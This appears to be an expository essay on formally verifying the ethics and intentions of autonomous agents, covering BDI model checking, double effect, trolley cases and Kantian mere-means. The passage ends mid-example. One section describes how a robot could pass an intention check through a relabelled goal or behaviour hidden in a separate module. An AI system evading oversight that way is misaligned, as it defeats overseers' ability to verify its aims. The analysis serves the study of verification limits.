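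An agent can combine strategies, for example by being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Commitment matters to an observer who learns of an intention before the agent acts on it. Even if a guard knows that Mill's tyrant threw the rope intending torture, the tyrant might still relent on deck if he is open-minded, but not if he is blindly committed.

Commitment and the trees do not specify how an agent arrives at its intentions, which Rao and Georgeff leave for later work. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) argue that research on intention needs closer links to automated planning and to the study of how agents revise their beliefs.

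### Checking a BDI program

In a running program, an intention is an entry in memory rather than a set of trees. A typical BDI program has a list of beliefs, a list of goals and a library of plans. Each plan specifies which goal it serves, what the agent must believe before using it, and which steps to take. When the program selects a plan for a goal, it adds the plan to its current intentions and starts carrying out the steps. Creel reports that the Procedural Reasoning System, an early BDI system, was first used to detect faults in NASA's Space Shuttle.

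Courier and Snoop, the two hospital robots, could run on programs like these:

| | Courier | Snoop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | *delivered* | *files_seen* |
| Condition for using the plan | the robot believes that the ward has ordered medicine | the robot believes that the screen is in room r |
| Steps | go to the ward, unload | go to room r, look at the screen |

When the screen is in the ward, both robots leave the same trace, but their memories differ, and a model checker can use that difference. It explores every run that a system could produce, while a monitor reads only one. *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher and Dennis, 2015) presents AJPF, a model checker for agent programs that builds on Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. When more than one thing can happen next, such as a sensor finding the screen in the ward or in the office, the checker follows one possibility, then goes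 back and follows the others.

AJPF's formulas combine temporal operators with statements about the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. To evaluate one of these statements, the checker looks at the program's data:

- BEL(p) is true if p is in the list of beliefs.
- GOAL(p) is true if p is in the list of goals.
- INTEND(p) is true if p is a goal for which the program has selected a plan.

The temporal operators then work as they do for ordinary traces. The hospital's rule might be:

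G ¬INTEND(*files_seen*)

Courier satisfies this formula in every run. Snoop violates it as soon as it selects its plan, before it leaves the corridor, and the checker returns that run as a counterexample. Fisher (2015) describes this kind of verification as a check on what the system "tries to do and why it decided to try", rather than on what it does.

The side-effect problem doesn't arise in a program that stores its intentions. The program can store the intention *filling* and the belief that fillings hurt, and *pain* will be among its intentions only if some plan or rule adds it. Looking up an intention doesn't require possible worlds, but the result depends entirely on what the programmer wrote.

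### Verifying an ethical choice

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to systems that may face ethical decisions, such as unmanned vehicles. Their BDI agent does the highest-level reasoning. They gave it an ethical policy for selecting plans, with ethical reasoning as a fallback when its ordinary plans run out. They proved that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

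Suppose an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its policy puts people's safety before property. It believes the field to the north is empty and the road to the south is busy, so it lands in the field. Even if there are hikers in the field, the aircraft has chosen the best available plan according to its beliefs, so the proof still holds. The proof would also hold if the safest place to land were a lake that none of the available plans included.

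The proof also takes the policy as given. Dennis and Fisher later ask, in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), which properties an ethical system should have, since some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They don't think that asking stakeholders about their values is enough to guarantee that such a system is correct.

An ethical policy need not mention intention. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied agent verification to a "consequence engine", part of a governor that assesses a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. If such a governor compares only outcomes, it will give the same score to a terror bombing and a strategic bombing with the same results. To apply double effect, it would need information about the role the deaths play in each pilot's plan.

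### When the label is wrong

Checking an agent's stored intentions is reliable only if the item labelled "intention" drives the agent's actions. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, consider BDI agents the easy case, because an investigator can "read off the intentions from where they are written in the code". Agents that learn their behaviour from data usually have no such entries, and even in a BDI program the entries can be wrong.

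Suppose Snoop's programmer replaces the name *files_seen* with *stock_checked* throughout the program. The robot still goes wherever the screen is and looks at the patients' files. But *files_seen* no longer appears among its intentions, so G ¬INTEND(*files_seen*) is true in every run, and Snoop passes. The model checker works correctly, but it compares names and has no information about what they stand for. An honest programmer who thought of the screen as a stock list might have chosen the same name.

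An incomplete plan library can have the same effect. Suppose the programmer gives Snoop an exact copy of Courier's goal and plan. The step "go to the ward" calls a navigation module, which is separate software that controls the wheels and the camera. On the way to the unloading point, this module stops the robot in front of the screen and photographs the files. The agent program treats the whole journey as one action towards the goal *delivered*. No plan mentions the files, so the robot passes the check again.

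Rao and Georgeff's logic leaves room for this too. One of its axioms requires an agent to attempt any basic action that it intends:

INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)

The converse is not an axiom, and Rao and Georgeff note that an agent may also do things it doesn't intend. A list of the agent's intentions can therefore be accurate but omit the reason for some of its behaviour.

An inspector who reads the plans as well as the labels can catch the renamed goal, because a robot that was checking stock would have no reason to follow the screen from room to room. But reading the plan library won't reveal that the robot takes photographs, because the instructions for taking them are in the navigation module. To discover this, the inspector has to examine that module too, or watch what the robot does on its way to the ward.

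## The doctrine of double effect as a test on plans

An inspector who checks an agent's stored intentions has to trust the programmer's labels. A plan gives the inspector more to check, because it lists the agent's steps. Anyone who also knows what each step does can work out whether a harm helps the agent reach its goal. Researchers in automated planning have used this to turn the doctrine of double effect into a procedure a computer can run.

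### The five conditions

The doctrine exists in several versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces one from the New Catholic Encyclopedia. The act must be good or at least indifferent, the agent may permit the bad effect but not will it, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be great enough to compensate. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, give five conditions:

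1. The act is morally good or neutral in itself.
2. The agent intends some good effect.
3. The agent intends no bad effect.
4. No bad effect is a means to the agent's goal.
5. The good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

Lindner and colleagues use "intends" only for the agent's goals and treat means separately, so the word has a narrower meaning here than in the bombers' case. Terror Bomber's goal is victory, so he obeys the ban on intending bad effects but breaks the ban on using them as means.

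The New Catholic Encyclopedia also tells agents to avoid the bad effect if they can get the good one without it. The five conditions leave this out. If a bystander could stop a runaway trolley harmlessly with a brake, but diverts it onto a man instead, his plan can still meet all five.

### Describing a plan to a computer

Lindner and colleagues describe a situation with variables, such as the position of a lever or whether a certain man is alive. A fact is a variable with a value, such as *lever = left*, and a state contains one fact for every variable. An action has preconditions, facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, facts that it makes true. Effects can also have conditions. For example, pulling the lever moves it to the left if it is on the right, and to the right if it is on the left.

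The formalism also includes outside events, which occur at fixed times without any action by the agent, provided their preconditions hold. A runaway trolley, for example, rolls forward at steps 1 and 2. The agent's goal is a list of facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes all of them true.

The modeller then gives every fact and action a value, which is negative for bad ones and positive for good ones. An action's value need not match the values of its effects, because the condition on the act concerns the kind of act it is. These values make four of the five conditions simple to check. No action in the plan may have a negative value. The goal must include at least one fact with a positive value and none with a negative value. The values of all the facts in the final state must add up to more than 0.

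The last condition is a weak reading of "sufficiently outweigh". It also counts facts that the plan doesn't affect. Suppose the model includes 100 people who are in no danger, each worth +1 while alive. A plan that saves one person and kills ten others as a side effect has a total of 100 + 1 − 10 = 91, and meets the condition easily. If the modeller leaves out the 100 people, the total is −9.

Another weakness of the test is that it counts only harms still present in the final state. A hospital robot might lock a patient in the bathroom so that it can unload without interruption, then let him out. The test misses this harm because the door is unlocked in the final state. Lindner and colleagues point out that a modeller can fix this by adding a fact that becomes true when the harm happens and stays true.

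### Deleting an effect

To check the ban on harmful means, the computer runs the plan again without the harmful effect, keeping the other actions and outside events the same. If the goal no longer comes about, the harm was a means to it. Removing the effect may leave a later action without one of its preconditions, which would halt the plan, so Lindner and colleagues skip any action that the agent can't perform.

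The same effect may also occur more than once. Suppose a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object in the room visible. Both actions produce the fact *room lit*, so the computer has to delete it from both. If it deletes only one, the other still lights the room. But deleting every occurrence isn't always right. If each press of a button switches a light from on to off or back, pressing it twice leaves the light as it was, just as not pressing it would, so the computer has to delete only one press to show that pressing the button matters.

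The definition therefore covers every combination of the actions that produce a fact. The fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal, but would fail to achieve it if the fact were removed from the effects of some set of those actions.

### The switch and the footbridge

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967 with a driver whose brakes have failed. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) added the two versions that Lindner and colleagues use. In one, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, where his body will stop it. Everyone Thomson asked thought the push impermissible, but she thought it permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley.

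In the model of the first case, the lever starts out pointing right, towards the five. If the bystander pulls it at step 0, the trolley moves to the left track at step 1 and kills the man at step 2. In the model of the second case, a single variable records whether the large man is *on the bridge* or *dead on the track*, and pushing him changes it from the first to the second. If he is still on the bridge when the trolley arrives, the trolley kills the five. In both models, the five are worth +5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man is worth +1 alive and −1 dead. The act of pulling the lever has a value of 0, and the act of pushing the man −1.

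| Condition | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| The act is good or neutral | met: its value is 0 | broken: its value is −1 |
| Some good goal | met: the five live, +5 | met: the five live, +5 |
| No bad goal | met | met |
| No harmful means | met: without the man's death, the five still live | broken: without *dead on the track*, the man is still on the bridge and the five die |
| More good than bad at the end | met: 5 − 1 = 4 | met: 5 − 1 = 4 |

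The computer permits the pull and forbids the push, as most people do. It forbids the push for two reasons. The first, that pushing is bad, shows little because the modellers built that judgement in. The second, that harm may not be used as a means, is more informative because the computer works out from the causal rules that the man's death helps to save the five.

The verdict also depends on the goal. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track. In the planning model, *the man is dead* replaces *the five are alive* as the goal. The action, the trace and the final state stay the same, but the plan fails the test because it now has a bad goal and no good one. Kamm offers the case as an objection to the doctrine, because it still seems permissible for the driver to turn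 the trolley.

Another objection is that the doctrine permits too much. In one of Foot's cases, a doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who can't be moved. With the same values as before, the plan's outcome is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and deleting the bystander's death doesn't affect the cure. The plan therefore meets the same conditions as pulling the lever, yet Foot, Thomson and Kamm all judge using the gas impermissible. Kamm suggests a reason. If nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away doesn't cause their safety, because that is what their safety consists in. The gas, however, merely causes the cure, and perhaps people may not use such a cause when it also directly kills someone. The planning model records only what leads to what, so it can't represent this difference.

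### How hard the check is

Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan against the doctrine of double effect is co-NP-complete, so there is a short proof whenever a plan fails the test. To show that a plan uses a harm as a means, one can name the harm and the occurrences of it to delete, and a computer can quickly confirm that the plan then no longer achieves its goal. Showing that a plan passes may require ruling out every set of deletions. If the harmful effect occurs 20 times, there are just over a million sets. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

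Utilitarianism is even harder to check. It permits a plan only if no reachable state is better than the plan's final state, and Lindner and colleagues show that deciding this is PSPACE-complete. By contrast, checking that no action in the plan is bad in itself takes only as long as reading the plan.

These results assume that somebody has already written down the plan, the causal rules and the values. If each harm in a plan occurs only once, checking the ban on harmful means takes one rerun per harm. Writing the description is then likely to take far more work than the computation.

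### A logic with an operator for intention

In a planning task, only the goal represents what the agent intends. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents intention separately, using a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. This logic combines rules about events and their effects over time with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. For example, I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t. Rules of proof give the operators their meaning, rather than possible worlds as in belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics.

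An action complies with their version of the doctrine if:

- nothing forbids the action;
- its net value, up to a chosen time horizon H, exceeds a chosen threshold γ;
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect;
- the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to perform the action.

They leave the last clause for future work because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

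Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for a means removes objects instead of effects. To check whether a man's death is a means to saving the others, one deletes every formula that mentions him and sees whether the others still survive. They call this definition "far from perfect" and say it works less intuitively when the good and bad effects involve the same objects. Suppose an operation cures a patient and leaves her with a scar. Deleting every formula about the patient also deletes her cure, so the scar seems to count as a means to it.

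The researchers ran the switch and footbridge cases with two people in danger instead of five, a value of −1 for each death and γ at 0.5. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, and only the clause about means distinguished them. Each description had just under 40 formulas. Simulation took about 0.6 seconds without the action, 1.1 seconds with the switch and 0.8 seconds with the push. Checking the clauses on prohibition and intention took 0.57 seconds for both cases together, while the clause on means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push. These examples are tiny, and no program can settle every such question because first-order logic is undecidable. The program also derived the intention to save the two people from premises the researchers supplied, including that the agent ought to save them and believes this, so it did not discover what any agent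 intended.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose two uses for the method. Engineers can build an agent that reasons in the logic and performs only compliant actions, or add the test as a layer on top of an existing system. For the second use, they explain that the test needs more than a utility function and a list of available actions. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine.

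Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody can verify a complete black box. An inspector could ask the system to report its intentions, but would then depend on its honesty. At a minimum, the inspector must be able to establish what the system intends at each time and what it is forbidden to do. A planner's intentions can be read from its explicit goal. This is not possible for a system that only maximises a reward, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest giving it explicit goal states as well.

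They also sketch a quicker test of means for planners. It counts one effect as a means to another if the first is a precondition of an action that comes before the action producing the second. In an earlier version of their paper, Lindner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robot announces tea, serves Bob and then serves Alice. Bob's wanting tea is a precondition of serving him, and the robot serves him before Alice, so the test wrongly counts Bob's wanting tea as a means to Alice's having it. The deletion test avoids this mistake because Alice still gets her tea when the effect that Bob wants tea is deleted.

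### What a checker needs besides the log

A log can supply the starting state and the actions that the agent carried out. Both methods need a good deal more:

| Input | Lindner and colleagues | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent intends | the goal of the plan | statements of what it intends at each time |
| How the world works | the preconditions and effects of every action, and the timed outside events | axioms about events and their effects |
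| What is good or bad | a value for every fact | a value for every effect at each time |
| Which acts are wrong in themselves | a value for every action | a list of prohibitions |
| How much good is enough | a total above 0 | a net value above γ |
| How far ahead to look | the end of the plan | the horizon H |

Whoever sets the rule can choose the values, the prohibitions and the threshold, but the goal has to come from the agent or from someone who knows how the agent works. If something interrupts the agent, the checker also needs the rest of the plan, which won't be in the log.

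The causal rules also have to describe the world as the agent believes it to be, because a pilot may not have been relying on what actually caused a surrender. If the enemy would in fact surrender only after losing both the military facility and the children's hospital, McMahan's strategic bomber would fail the deletion test, even if he thought destroying the facility alone would be enough.

### A harm that helps without being the reason

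We may not be able to tell what an agent intends, even with an accurate model of its beliefs. Thomson's loop case is the usual example. The side track now loops back to the main track, so a trolley sent along it would reach the five from the other side if nothing stopped it. The man on the side track is large enough to stop it. If the bystander pulls the lever, the trolley hits the man and the five live.

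In the plan, the trolley kills the man at step 2, and at step 3 it kills the five if he is still alive. If one deletes his death, the five die, so his death is a means to saving them. The computer therefore forbids the pull, though it permits the same pull on an ordinary side track. Thomson thinks the bystander may pull the lever in both cases, because an extra bit of track can't make a major moral difference.

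Many philosophers concluded that double effect can't explain our judgments about trolleys. That conclusion depends on Thomson's judgment about the loop case, which rests on her view of the ordinary switch case. But Kamm reports that Thomson came to believe in 2008 that a bystander may not turn the trolley even onto an ordinary side track.

Kamm's own response, in her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*, is the doctrine of triple effect. She distinguishes doing something *in order to* bring an effect about from doing it *because* the effect will come about. Suppose a host would like to give a party, but not if she has to clean up alone. She expects that her guests will feel indebted and help, so she goes ahead. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

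On this view, the bystander in the loop case turns the trolley to get it away from the five. That creates a new danger, since the trolley could come round and hit them from behind. He is willing to turn it because the man's body will stop the trolley from reaching them, but he doesn't turn it in order to hit the man. He relies on the harm to achieve his goal but doesn't intend it. The distinction is subtle, because turning the trolley does the five no lasting good unless it hits the man.

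If the distinction holds, it should affect how the bystander plans. A bystander who intended the collision would have a reason to keep the man from climbing off the track, while one who merely counted on it could leave the lever alone if the man looked likely to escape. If the man never tried to get away, a log of either bystander's actions would not show this difference.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe triple effect as permitting an agent to act even when a harm serves as a means, as long as the agent doesn't explicitly intend the harm. They consider it covered by their formalization, but they simulated only the switch and the push. As written, their clause on means would forbid the pull in the loop case, since the trolley would reach the five if the man weren't there. Without that clause, the program would permit the pull but also the push from the footbridge, because no other clause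 distinguished the push from the switch. It would need another rule to establish that a person who pushes the man intends to harm him, while the bystander at the loop does not.

### The problem of closeness

In his Tanner Lectures, Bennett observes that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well, and he might be delighted. So he might offer a different defence, that he intends only the appearance of death and foresees their actual deaths as a side effect.

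Foot had already raised a similar problem in 1967. In her example, a fat man leading a party of explorers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth. The water behind them is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might claim that they intend only to blow him out of the opening and foresee that this will kill him. Foot thought this claim absurd, because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him.

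But it is unclear how closely a harm must be tied to a means to count as part of it. If agents can describe their means so precisely that the harm drops out, double effect forbids almost nothing. If everything that always accompanies a means counts as part of it, double effect may forbid acts that its defenders want to allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traditional pair of cases. Double effect is supposed to permit removing a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, but not an abortion to save her life, yet it is hard to find a reason for calling the fetus's death intended in the abortion and merely foreseen in the womb's removal.

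Warren Quinn replied in 1989 by changing what the agent has to intend. In what he calls direct agency, an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed partly as a result. The agent need not intend the harm itself. Terror Bomber bombs the civilians because what happens to them will frighten the enemy, so his agency is direct whether he needs them dead or only apparently dead. The explorers also act on the man's body to get out. Strategic Bomber has no use for the children in the school, so his agency is indirect. Quinn thinks direct agency needs a stronger justification than indirect agency, but he doesn't forbid it outright.

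His distinction puts some acts that double effect usually excuses into the more suspect group. One example is a soldier throwing himself on a grenade to shield his comrades. Defenders of double effect have often described his death as a side effect, but he involves himself because his body will absorb the blast. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone else had shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly think that this person intended the harm to him.

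In a later reply, from 2006, William FitzPatrick tries to say what excessive closeness is. He distinguishes a means that causes a harm from one that constitutes it. Blowing a man to pieces constitutes his death in those circumstances, rather than causing it through some further process, so anyone who intends to blow him up can't claim that his death is unintended. This handles the cave case well, but the footbridge case less clearly. If the man stops the trolley and dies of his injuries an hour later, his death is an effect of the collision, and the person who pushed him could still call it a side effect. Quinn's account doesn't have this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution to the problem of closeness has emerged.

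### Choosing the variables

The writer of a planning model has to settle such questions before the computer can check anything. Lindner and colleagues describe the man on the footbridge with one variable, which combines where he is with whether he is alive. A model could instead use separate variables for his location and whether he is alive. The push then moves him to the track, and the trolley kills him if he is there, or the five if he is still on the bridge. Giving the push a value of 0 isolates the ban on harmful means.

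| Model of the footbridge | Bad fact to delete | What happens without it | Is the harm a means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | *dead on the track* | he stays on the bridge and the five die | yes |
| Two variables, only his death is bad | *dead* | his body stops the trolley, he survives and the five live | no |
| Two variables, being on the track is also bad | *on the track* | he stays on the bridge and the five die | yes |

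In the middle row the push meets all five conditions, and the computer classifies it as permissible. The deletion leaves a large man on the rails who has stopped a trolley and survived. That is physically absurd, but the formalism has no rule against it. The two-variable model also describes the physics more accurately, so adding detail doesn't protect against the wrong verdict. In the last row the push is forbidden again because the modeller counts putting someone in a trolley's path as bad in itself, which is close to Quinn's view.

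In Terror Bomber, using separate variables for whether the civilians are dead and whether the enemy believes they are doesn't by itself change the verdict. If the model makes the belief depend on the deaths, deleting the deaths also removes the belief and the victory, so the deaths are a means. If the modeller instead has the explosion cause both the deaths and the belief, the enemy still surrenders without the deaths, and Bennett's defence succeeds.

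Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is less sensitive to this choice because it removes the person, not just the death. Without the large man, nothing stops the trolley, however many variables describe him. Without the civilians, there is nobody whose apparent death could frighten the enemy. But the same test clears the explorers of using the fat man's death as a means, because if he weren't there, the mouth of the cave would be open and they could walk out.

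A modeller's moral views may affect these choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If an agent diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower, people may say that the agent intended his death. The same people may call the death a side effect if the agent diverts the trolley to save five lives. A modeller with this tendency could treat a harm as part of the means because the act already seems wrong, and the computer's result would then reflect the modeller's opinion.

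Conversely, a model can forbid something its makers never meant to forbid. Dennis and Fisher report such a case from their work on a smart home that follows double effect. During a fire at night, the home can turn on the lights and start an evacuation. People can leave only if they can see, so they need the lights on. The model gives people's safety a value of +10 and *lights on* a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity.

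The total is well above zero, but the home did not evacuate people because the lights were counted as a bad effect and were also a means to getting people out. The developers had missed this, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve the model would have missed it too. Those who worked on the system disagreed about how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves would then no longer count as bad, and the electricity use would not be a means to the evacuation, because it doesn't itself help people find the door.

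## Using a person merely as a means

Kant's formula of humanity requires treating people as ends and never merely as means. A checker applying it looks for people among the agent's means, where a checker applying double effect would look for harms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, "humanity" here means the capacities that let people choose their own ends and pursue them rationally.

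Kant's formula distinguishes between using a person, using a person merely as a means, and treating a person as an end. He holds that using a person merely as a means is always wrong. But avoiding this isn't enough to act rightly, because someone can fail to treat a person as an end without using them at all, for example by showing contempt for them.

### Using someone

A person can benefit from others without using them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, a runner enjoys the singing of a stranger she passes, but she doesn't use him because she does nothing to him. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to catch a falling child does something to the spectator, but she doesn't use him either, because he is only an obstacle to her plan. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein therefore proposes that an agent uses another person if the agent (1)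 intentionally does something to or with that person to reach an end, and (2) intends the person's presence or participation to help reach it.

By this definition, a passenger uses a taxi driver. Unlike a horse, the driver can agree to the arrangement. If he has freely chosen his work and the passenger pays the agreed price, the passenger uses him but not merely as a means. O'Neill (2004) points out in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief* that two people can also use each other. A customer who cashes a cheque uses the bank teller to get money, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living.

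### Use without harm, harm without use

The ban on using a person merely as a means may apply even when nobody is harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a salesman who threatens to tell everyone in the office something private about his office manager unless she gets him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone already knows it, and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she takes the threat for a bad joke and agrees. Some philosophers think he has used her merely as a means and wronged her. Others think he has only revealed a faulty attitude. A checker applying double effect would have no harm to examine in this case.

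The ban can also allow serious harm. Strategic Bomber doesn't use the children in the school at all, so the ban would not forbid the bombing even if the factory made nothing of military value. Double effect would still require some proportion between their deaths and the good he does.

Anyone who wants to condemn that raid with Kant's formula has to rely on its other half, the demand to treat people as ends. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* raises a difficulty for this. Kleingeld emphasises that the ban on using people merely as means covers only the people an agent uses. If the demand to treat people as ends has the same limit, the formula gives agents no positive duties towards anyone else, and this half doesn't protect the children either.

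### What the other person could agree to

Kant's example of mere use is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but intends to keep the money. Kant says the lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment, and philosophers disagree about why.

O'Neill argues that using someone merely as a means involves them in a scheme to which they could not in principle consent. If a borrower falsely promises to repay a loan, the lender doesn't know what the borrower is doing, so he cannot accept or refuse it. Coercion also rules out consent, because a mugger will take the wallet whatever the victim says.

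Parfit (2002) gives a harder test case in *What We Could Rationally Will*. A gangster regards most other people as tools and would injure them whenever it benefited him. He pays for a cup of coffee, but he would rob the seller if it were worth the trouble, just as he would smash a vending machine.

O'Neill applies her test to the agent's maxim, the principle on which the agent acts. If the gangster's maxim is "buy coffee", the seller can consent to it, because she knows that she is selling coffee and can refuse. If it is "get coffee in whatever way is least trouble for me", she doesn't know about it and would hardly agree to a maxim that allows robbery. Someone has to decide which maxim explains the purchase before applying the test.

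Innocent people also seem to fail the test. A passer-by who resuscitates a collapsed jogger fails it because the jogger can't consent. One could narrow the test to cases where the agent took away the other person's ability to consent. The passer-by would then pass, but a man who lies to his sister-in-law to keep his wife's birthday party a surprise would still fail. An attacker who finds a victim somebody else has drugged would pass.

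Parfit instead takes Kant to forbid treating people in ways to which they could not *rationally* consent, because people who say "I can't possibly consent to that" usually mean that they have decisive reasons to refuse. A lender might rationally give his money away, but in most cases he could not rationally consent to someone tricking him out of it.

This version has trouble with Parfit's variant of the footbridge, in which a bystander can open a trapdoor and drop a woman in front of a train to save five people. Parfit thinks she could rationally jump, and so could rationally consent to the bystander dropping her. If the bystander treats people only in ways to which they could rationally consent, he doesn't use her merely as a means, even if she refuses. Parfit adds that the act may still be wrong for another reason. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his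 organs to five others might not be using him merely as a means, even while the patient begs for his life. Some philosophers consider this a serious flaw in this version.

Kerstein has worked on another of Kant's claims in the passage, that the lender can't share the borrower's end. On one version of this idea, a person can't share an agent's end if pursuing it would defeat an end of their own that they would refuse to give up. The lender needs his money back to pay the rent, so he can't share the borrower's end of keeping it. The coffee seller can share the gangster's end of getting coffee for the usual price. But if two tennis players each want to be the year's top player, neither can share the other's end, so a fair match between them seems to count as mere use under this test.

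### Actual consent

Other philosophers require actual consent. Under Kleingeld's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent uses someone merely as a means if the agent uses them without making the use conditional, "as a matter of moral principle", on their genuine consent. Kleingeld calls this an "agent-focused" interpretation in her reply to critics, *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), because the other person's consent isn't enough unless the agent is also acting on a principle that requires it.

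The false promiser violates this condition by getting the lender's agreement through deceit. The gangster appears to violate it too. The seller does consent, but he would have taken the coffee without her consent if he had stood to gain by robbing her. On this account, he uses her merely as a means, even though he behaves exactly like any other customer.

Emergencies are again a problem. A doctor may try an experimental treatment on an unconscious patient because nothing else could save him, and use the results in a study. She doesn't make this conditional on his actual consent, but she doesn't seem to be merely using him. It also doesn't seem wrong to stand where a stranger's body keeps the sun out of one's eyes, although few people would ask the stranger first.

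### What the agent would have done

Parfit thinks that whether an agent uses someone merely as a means depends on the agent's attitude. In his view, someone who treats another person as a means doesn't treat them *merely* as a means if a moral belief or concern limits, in some important way, what they would do to that person. Parfit's mother once met bandits on a Chinese river whose principles let them take only half of anyone's property. They let her choose whether to lose her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Parfit thinks they didn't treat her merely as a means, even if they acted wrongly.

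The gangster has no such limits, so he does treat the coffee seller merely as a means. Yet Parfit thinks that only the gangster's attitude is wrong, and that he does nothing wrong by paying for his coffee.

Robert Audi's definition also depends on attitude. An agent treats someone merely as a means if the agent acts towards them only for instrumental reasons, has no concern for any other aspect of the act, and is disposed not to acquire such a concern. The gangster probably meets this definition too.

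The false promise is a harder case for both definitions. Suppose the borrower would never murder the lender's family, and would not have made the promise if it were likely to bankrupt the lender. He then has some concern for the lender and some limits on his conduct, so neither Parfit's nor Audi's definition seems to cover him. Yet he is still Kant's standard example of someone who uses another person merely as a means.

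On Melissa Fahmy's simpler definition, an agent uses someone merely as a means when the use violates a duty owed to that person. The definition gives the expected answer in both cases, but only someone who already knows what people owe each other can apply it.

| Account | False promise | Gangster buys coffee | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible consent (O'Neill) | mere use | not mere use, if his maxim is to buy coffee | whether the other person could refuse what the agent is really doing |
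| Shared ends (Kerstein) | mere use | not mere use | whether the agent's end would defeat one of the other person's |
| Actual consent (Kleingeld) | mere use | mere use | whether the agent acts on a principle of requiring consent |
| Attitude (Parfit, Audi) | not mere use, if the borrower has some concern for the lender | mere use, but not wrong | what limits the agent's treatment of the other person |
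| Duty (Fahmy) | mere use | not mere use | what the agent owes the other person |

Parfit's account makes mere use especially hard to observe, as another of his cases shows. A malfunctioning machine is about to kill you, and you can save yourself only by injuring a stranger called Blue without her consent. Destroying one of her fingers would save your life but leave you paralysed, while destroying two would leave you unharmed. You believe that only saving a life can justify destroying a finger, so you destroy one and accept paralysis. Parfit says that you are clearly not treating Blue merely as a means, because someone who saw her as a tool would destroy both fingers.

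The threat of paralysis disappears before you act, and you take one finger, which is now all that even a ruthless person would take. Parfit thinks this change can't make you guilty of merely using Blue, since you *would* have accepted paralysis for Blue's sake. He adds that the same would be true if you had never had that option. So two people can each take one finger and behave identically, while only one of them treats Blue merely as a means, because they differ in whether they would have accepted paralysis for Blue's sake, a choice neither ever faced.

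Parfit concludes that the ban on mere use should apply to attitudes. For acts, he prefers a principle that forbids harming people without their consent unless doing so is the only way to achieve a good aim and the harm is not out of proportion to that aim. Under that principle, the gangster may bruise a stranger's leg if nothing else will save his child's life, however little he cares about the stranger.

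### Kantian causal agency models

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned the formula into definitions that a computer can check. Their *Kantian causal agency models* contain:

- actions, background conditions and consequences, each of which is either true or false;
- an equation for each consequence, stating what makes it true;
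- a set of goals for each action;
- a list of moral patients, meaning the people whose treatment matters, including the agent;
- a record of which actions and consequences affect which patients, and whether for better (+) or worse (−).

One fact causes another if both are true and intervening to make the first false would make the second false too. Lindner and colleagues' deletion test for plans uses the same kind of comparison.

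An action treats a patient as an *end* if at least one of its goals affects the patient positively and none affects them negatively. For *means*, Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions. Under Reading 1, an action treats a patient as a means if it causes something that affects the patient and that in turn causes a goal. Under Reading 2, it is enough that the action causes something that affects the patient, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal. With either reading, the rule is:

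for every patient p: Means(p) → End(p)

Effects count whether they are good or bad, so the rule can forbid an act that pleases everyone. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice's delight. The model has two equations:

alice_happy := give_flowers

celia_happy := alice_happy

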